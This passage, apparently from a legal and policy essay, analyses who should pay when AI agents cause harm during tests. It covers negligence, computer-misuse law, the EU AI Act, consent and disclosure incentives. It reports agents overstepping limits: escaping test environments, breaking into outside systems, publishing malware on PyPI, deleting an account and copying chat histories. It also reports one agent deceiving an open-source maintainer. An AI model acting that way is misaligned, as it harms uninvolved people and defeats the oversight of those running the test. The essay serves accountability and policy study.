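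| The organisations attacked | Their own passwords and public applications | Weak passwords, services open without a login, a debug page that exposed credentials |
| PyPI | The public registry | It accepted the malicious package, then removed it after about an hour |

Irregular left a network connection open, and Anthropic's prompt did not name the permitted targets. Naming the targets would have made the open connection matter less, and sealing the network would have made the prompt harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that measures on both sides could have prevented the incidents. The victims' weak security made the attacks easier, but it did not amount to consent, and a court would at most reduce the damages.

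OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through flawed software from an outside supplier. In the British case, a state institute, AISI, opened the internet connection, wrote the prompts and was responsible for the monitoring, so it has no contractor to share the blame with.

### Computer-misuse law

Hacking laws mostly target people who mean to break in. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Claude entered computers without permission, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the connection was open, so it is hard to identify anyone who intended the access.

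A court can't base liability on the model's state of mind, because a model is not a legal person. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), warn that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using software that has no intentions. They propose judging the people behind the software by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Most of these cases would then become negligence cases.

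OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic because one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. But suspecting that agents might get out again is not the same as intending to enter Hugging Face. One part of the American Act punishes recklessly causing damage, but only if the access itself was intentional. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they would have to prove the same intent, and the Act bars claims for negligently designed software.

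Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, accusing OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law in the attack on Hugging Face. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue directly under that law, so LASST uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice seek an injunction. LASST seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering systems without authorisation, but no damages.

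LASST, the safety group suing OpenAI over the autonomous hack of Hugging Face, says it lost staff time explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI can argue that explaining such incidents is LASST's normal work.

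The complaint also cites AB 316, a Californian law that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. This probably helps LASST less than it seems to, because a plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, and the anti-hacking law requires that somebody "knowingly" accessed a system. The warnings from May are probably LASST's best evidence of knowledge. LASST also accuses OpenAI of switching off its safeguards and then supervising the agents poorly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Those allegations would fit a negligence claim better, but Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff and it has not joined the suit. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

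### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the tester owed them a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates. The victim does not have to show that the tester intended the harm.

American judges sometimes express breach as a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A person is negligent to omit a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the loss, *L*:

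*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a test environment has a 1% chance of leading to a break-in that costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss, *P* × *L*, is then $5,000, but an engineer needs only a few minutes to try contacting an outside address. Skipping that check looks negligent even if the true probability is much lower. The case for live monitoring is less clear. At a hypothetical $10 a run, monitoring the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would have cost about $1.4 million. Even if it had prevented all six harmful runs found there, it would have been worth the money only if those runs did more than about $235,000 of damage each, on average.

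Anthropic would have a weak defense if it argued that the model's own choices broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. The defense is weak because the risk that a hacking agent will hack somebody is the reason for containing it.

Whether harm was foreseeable depends on what was known when it happened. Anthropic's agents had already done their damage when a commentary on Mondaq warned, after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, that the risk lay in the test environment. The commentary then presented Anthropic's disclosure as proof. Anthropic's lawyers could say that nobody expected a model to spend hours getting an account on a public registry. A victim could reply that, whatever was known about language models, any competent security engineer would have foreseen trouble from an attacking program with an unchecked connection. The victim's argument seems stronger to me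 only on the open connection itself, because the particular form of the attack was harder to predict.

Surprise is a much weaker excuse for harm done after 21 July. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders four days after OpenAI's announcement. Trajectory Labs ran its test in October, when every professional evaluator had several published cases to learn from.

The victims' largest obstacle is probably the kind of harm they suffered. American courts generally do not compensate people for financial losses caused by negligence unless they were also injured, their property was damaged, or they had a special relationship with the defendant. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The user account that Opus 4.7 deleted might count as damaged property, though courts disagree about whether data qualifies. The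 hours a company spent replacing its passwords might be treated as a purely financial loss.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some activities make a person liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. American courts usually ask whether the activity carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and whether it is uncommon.

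Testing hacking agents is uncommon, but the Anthropic case fits the rest of the definition badly because a simple check would have prevented it and nobody suffered physical harm. OpenAI's case fits better because its agents used flaws that nobody knew about, but the harm was also to data. A court applying today's rule would probably refuse to impose strict liability in either case.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that the law should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and that courts should award punitive damages that reflect how much worse an incident could have been. One advantage for testing is that a developer would have to consider how many runs it needs. Courts applying negligence law ask whether the developer took enough care, but seldom whether it should have launched tens of thousands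 of agents at all.

### What a contract can settle

The contract between a developer and its evaluator can determine which of them ultimately pays for the harm, but it can't take away an outsider's right to sue, because the outsider never signed it.

SC Media notes that most incident clauses in evaluation contracts cover only the customer's own engagement. An evaluator must therefore report exposed data or an unauthorised action in that customer's test, but perhaps not a defect it finds in another customer's. The column proposes giving customers the right to make the evaluator check their past runs for a faulty configuration. Small customers would gain most, since large developers can often get the answer by asking.

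A company that promises to pay for damage may not have enough money to do so. Suppose an evaluator has assets of $5 million, and its test carries a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, but the evaluator's own expected loss is only $50,000, because it can lose no more than its assets. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $100,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk. Irregular is also a small company. Insurance would help, and so would keeping the developer liable, if that led it to check the evaluator's work.

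### How far the EU AI Act reaches into testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

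Scannell's argument about Article 2(8) is stronger. The article's exclusion for pre-release testing has no exception for tests with outside effects. Its exception for real-world conditions covers only planned trials, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary tests outside a laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. To run such a trial of a high-risk system, for example in recruitment, a company needs an approved plan and, as a rule, the participants' informed consent, and it is liable under ordinary law for any damage. The result is odd, because a company needs approval for a planned trial on consenting people but can claim the exclusion when its agents reach strangers by accident.

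Article 55 gives the Commission a more promising argument. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Only OpenAI had access to its research model, an arrangement that Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls internal deployment. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so the Commission's case is stronger for the agents that ran on it.

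Another problem is that the duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine only on 2 August 2026, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, before those powers began. The companies could contest a fine for conduct before August, but it would be harder to contest one for a risk assessment that they left unrevised afterwards. That may be why the Commission has asked how they changed their assessments after the incidents, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports.

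The companies' answers arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine would go to the EU budget, so a company whose data an agent had copied would still have to bring its own claim.

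### Should the developer answer for everything?

Existing law leaves many victims without a clear claim. A simple alternative would make the developer answer for every test-time effect of its models, whoever was careless. The argument runs like this:

1. Tests of capable agents put outsiders at risk, and those outsiders cannot refuse or prepare.
2. The developer creates this risk. It builds the model, decides when to test it, and benefits from the results.
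3. Whoever creates a risk for their own benefit should pay when it harms people who had no choice.
4. The developer can usually reduce the risk, insure against it and spread the cost better than anyone else.
5. So the developer should pay for all harm done in tests of its models.

The claim that outsiders have no choice is hard to dispute, although companies can improve their own security. The claim that the developer creates the risk holds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases but not in all the others. AISI chose to give its agents internet access, and Trajectory Labs reportedly used Google's model through the ordinary service for outside developers. Google did not decide to run that test and may not have known about it.

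A developer could argue that it hired a specialist to build the test environment and that the specialist made the mistake. American law often accepts this defence for ordinary contractors, but not when the work is inherently dangerous, because otherwise a company could avoid liability by hiring a small firm to do its riskiest jobs. The same reasoning seems right here, so the victim should be able to claim from Anthropic without first working out who misunderstood whom, and Anthropic can then recover a share from Irregular.

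People told Mythos 5 to break into a target, removed the classifiers that might have stopped it, and let it work for hours without watching, though nobody told it to publish malware on the real PyPI. A company that sets up such a process has enough to do with the outcome to owe compensation, but not enough for a criminal conviction. The objection that nobody directed the act justifies keeping punishment separate from compensation.

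Liability for harm done during a test might lead a developer to run fewer tests or refuse access to outsiders, and the public would then learn about a dangerous ability only after release. The deterrent is strongest for independent evaluators, who earn little from a test and could be bankrupted by one lawsuit. However, developers need test results for their own safety decisions, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most powerful models on the European market. Liability would also make safer designs, such as a simulated registry, more attractive than testing on the open internet, and some reduction in the largest and least contained tests would be welcome.

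**Liability deters disclosure.** This is the most serious objection, because the organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company *C* in compensation. If it stays silent, there is a chance *q* that the incident comes out anyway, and then it pays *C* plus a fine *F* for concealment. Considering only money, reporting is cheaper when:

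*C* < *q*(*C* + *F*), or equivalently *F* > *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If a company owes $1 million in damages for harm done during a test, and unreported harm has a 10% chance of being discovered, a fine for silence on top of the damages has to exceed $9 million to make reporting cost less on average. A company that expects no such fine saves money on average by staying silent.

A safe harbour could help by waiving fines and punitive damages for companies that report promptly, while still allowing victims to receive compensation. It should require the company to keep its records and the model available to investigators. It should not cover harm that occurs after the company has had warnings, so OpenAI could not have used it for an attack that came two weeks after its responders found the message board.

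The law could also protect candid analysis. In July Anthropic listed checks that could have prevented its incidents, and a victim's lawyer could quote that list in court. In aviation, American law partly addresses this problem by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, though lawyers can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for independent reports on AI tests would give companies less reason to keep investigators out.

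With these changes, I would put the primary duty on whoever decides to run the test, usually the developer. International nuclear conventions similarly make a plant's operator liable for an accident, whatever its suppliers did, and require it to hold insurance. Under my proposal, Anthropic would answer for its own incidents, AISI for the British one, and Trajectory Labs for the attempts on Epoch AI. An evaluator could still claim a share of the cost from a developer that knew a model tended to behave badly and failed to mention it.

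### People who never agreed to take part

During a government test, Mythos 5 tried to deceive an open-source maintainer, who had to deal with pressure from invented people. Compensation would do little for the maintainer, who apparently lost no money and did not fall for the deception, so there are few damages to claim. There might also be no court that could hear the claim. British law allows people to sue the government for many civil wrongs, but American law generally protects foreign states from claims for deceit.

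Research on human subjects has rules about what a study may impose on people. Under the American *Belmont Report* (1979), researchers should respect people's choices, weigh risks against benefits, and distribute both fairly. A review board checks studies in advance. It can approve some without consent, including ones that deceive participants, if the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done otherwise. Researchers often have to explain the deception afterwards.

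AISI's exercise might never have reached such a board. The American rules define a subject as someone *about whom* the researcher gathers information, and AISI was studying models. A 2021 case shows the weakness of that definition. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's board had decided this was not research on humans. The maintainers strongly disagreed, and one of the most senior banned contributions from the whole university. Those researchers at least chose what to send and said they had stopped the flawed code from being merged, whereas AISI did not control what was sent or who received it.

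The *Menlo Report* (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security published to adapt the Belmont principles to computer research, covers other people a study may affect as well as its direct subjects, so it suits agent tests better. A board using it could have asked AISI whether the agents needed to write to websites as well as read them, how they might contact people, and who would notice if they did. GitHub later confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. AISI did the decent thing by telling the affected users afterwards, but that doesn't count as consent.

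Testers cannot ask for consent from a person the agent has not yet chosen. They can get it from a known organisation, as when Epoch AI agreed to later experiments on its website. For everyone else, testers can only keep the risk low, stop quickly and make amends. Review would slow some tests, but a board could approve sealed tests as a class and reserve its time for those with an open connection, such as AISI's exercise.

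### Inquiries and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a demand for information of more than 50 pages on 14 October, and required testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. By early November the FTC had announced no action against either company. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that the investigation could be expensive and lead to changes in its models' design.

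To prove an unfair practice, the FTC must show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Outsiders could hardly avoid harm from a test they didn't know about. It is less clear whether they count as the company's consumers, although the users whose chat histories Opus 4.7 copied were certainly customers of some company. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson says companies must answer for harm from their chatbots, and that records show the systems were following instructions. His second claim is too simple for the Hugging Face attack, in which agents recognised that they were out of scope. But that doesn't much affect his main point, because a company's responsibility shouldn't depend on whether its agent followed instructions.

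The inquiry also affects outside investigators. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a CBS report that the FTC plans to request information from METR. The request may produce evidence the companies kept out of public reports, but company staff may speak less freely to METR if they expect a regulator to learn what they said.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, Axios reported. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who is to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks in the new Congress. She was responding to a study of how people could misuse released chatbots, so the hearing may not cover harm done during tests.

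The companies' main public commitment is the accord that six of them signed at the White House on 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls it self-regulatory. According to the Associated Press, the accord provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. But it is voluntary, so it gives no right to compensation to a company harmed by a test.
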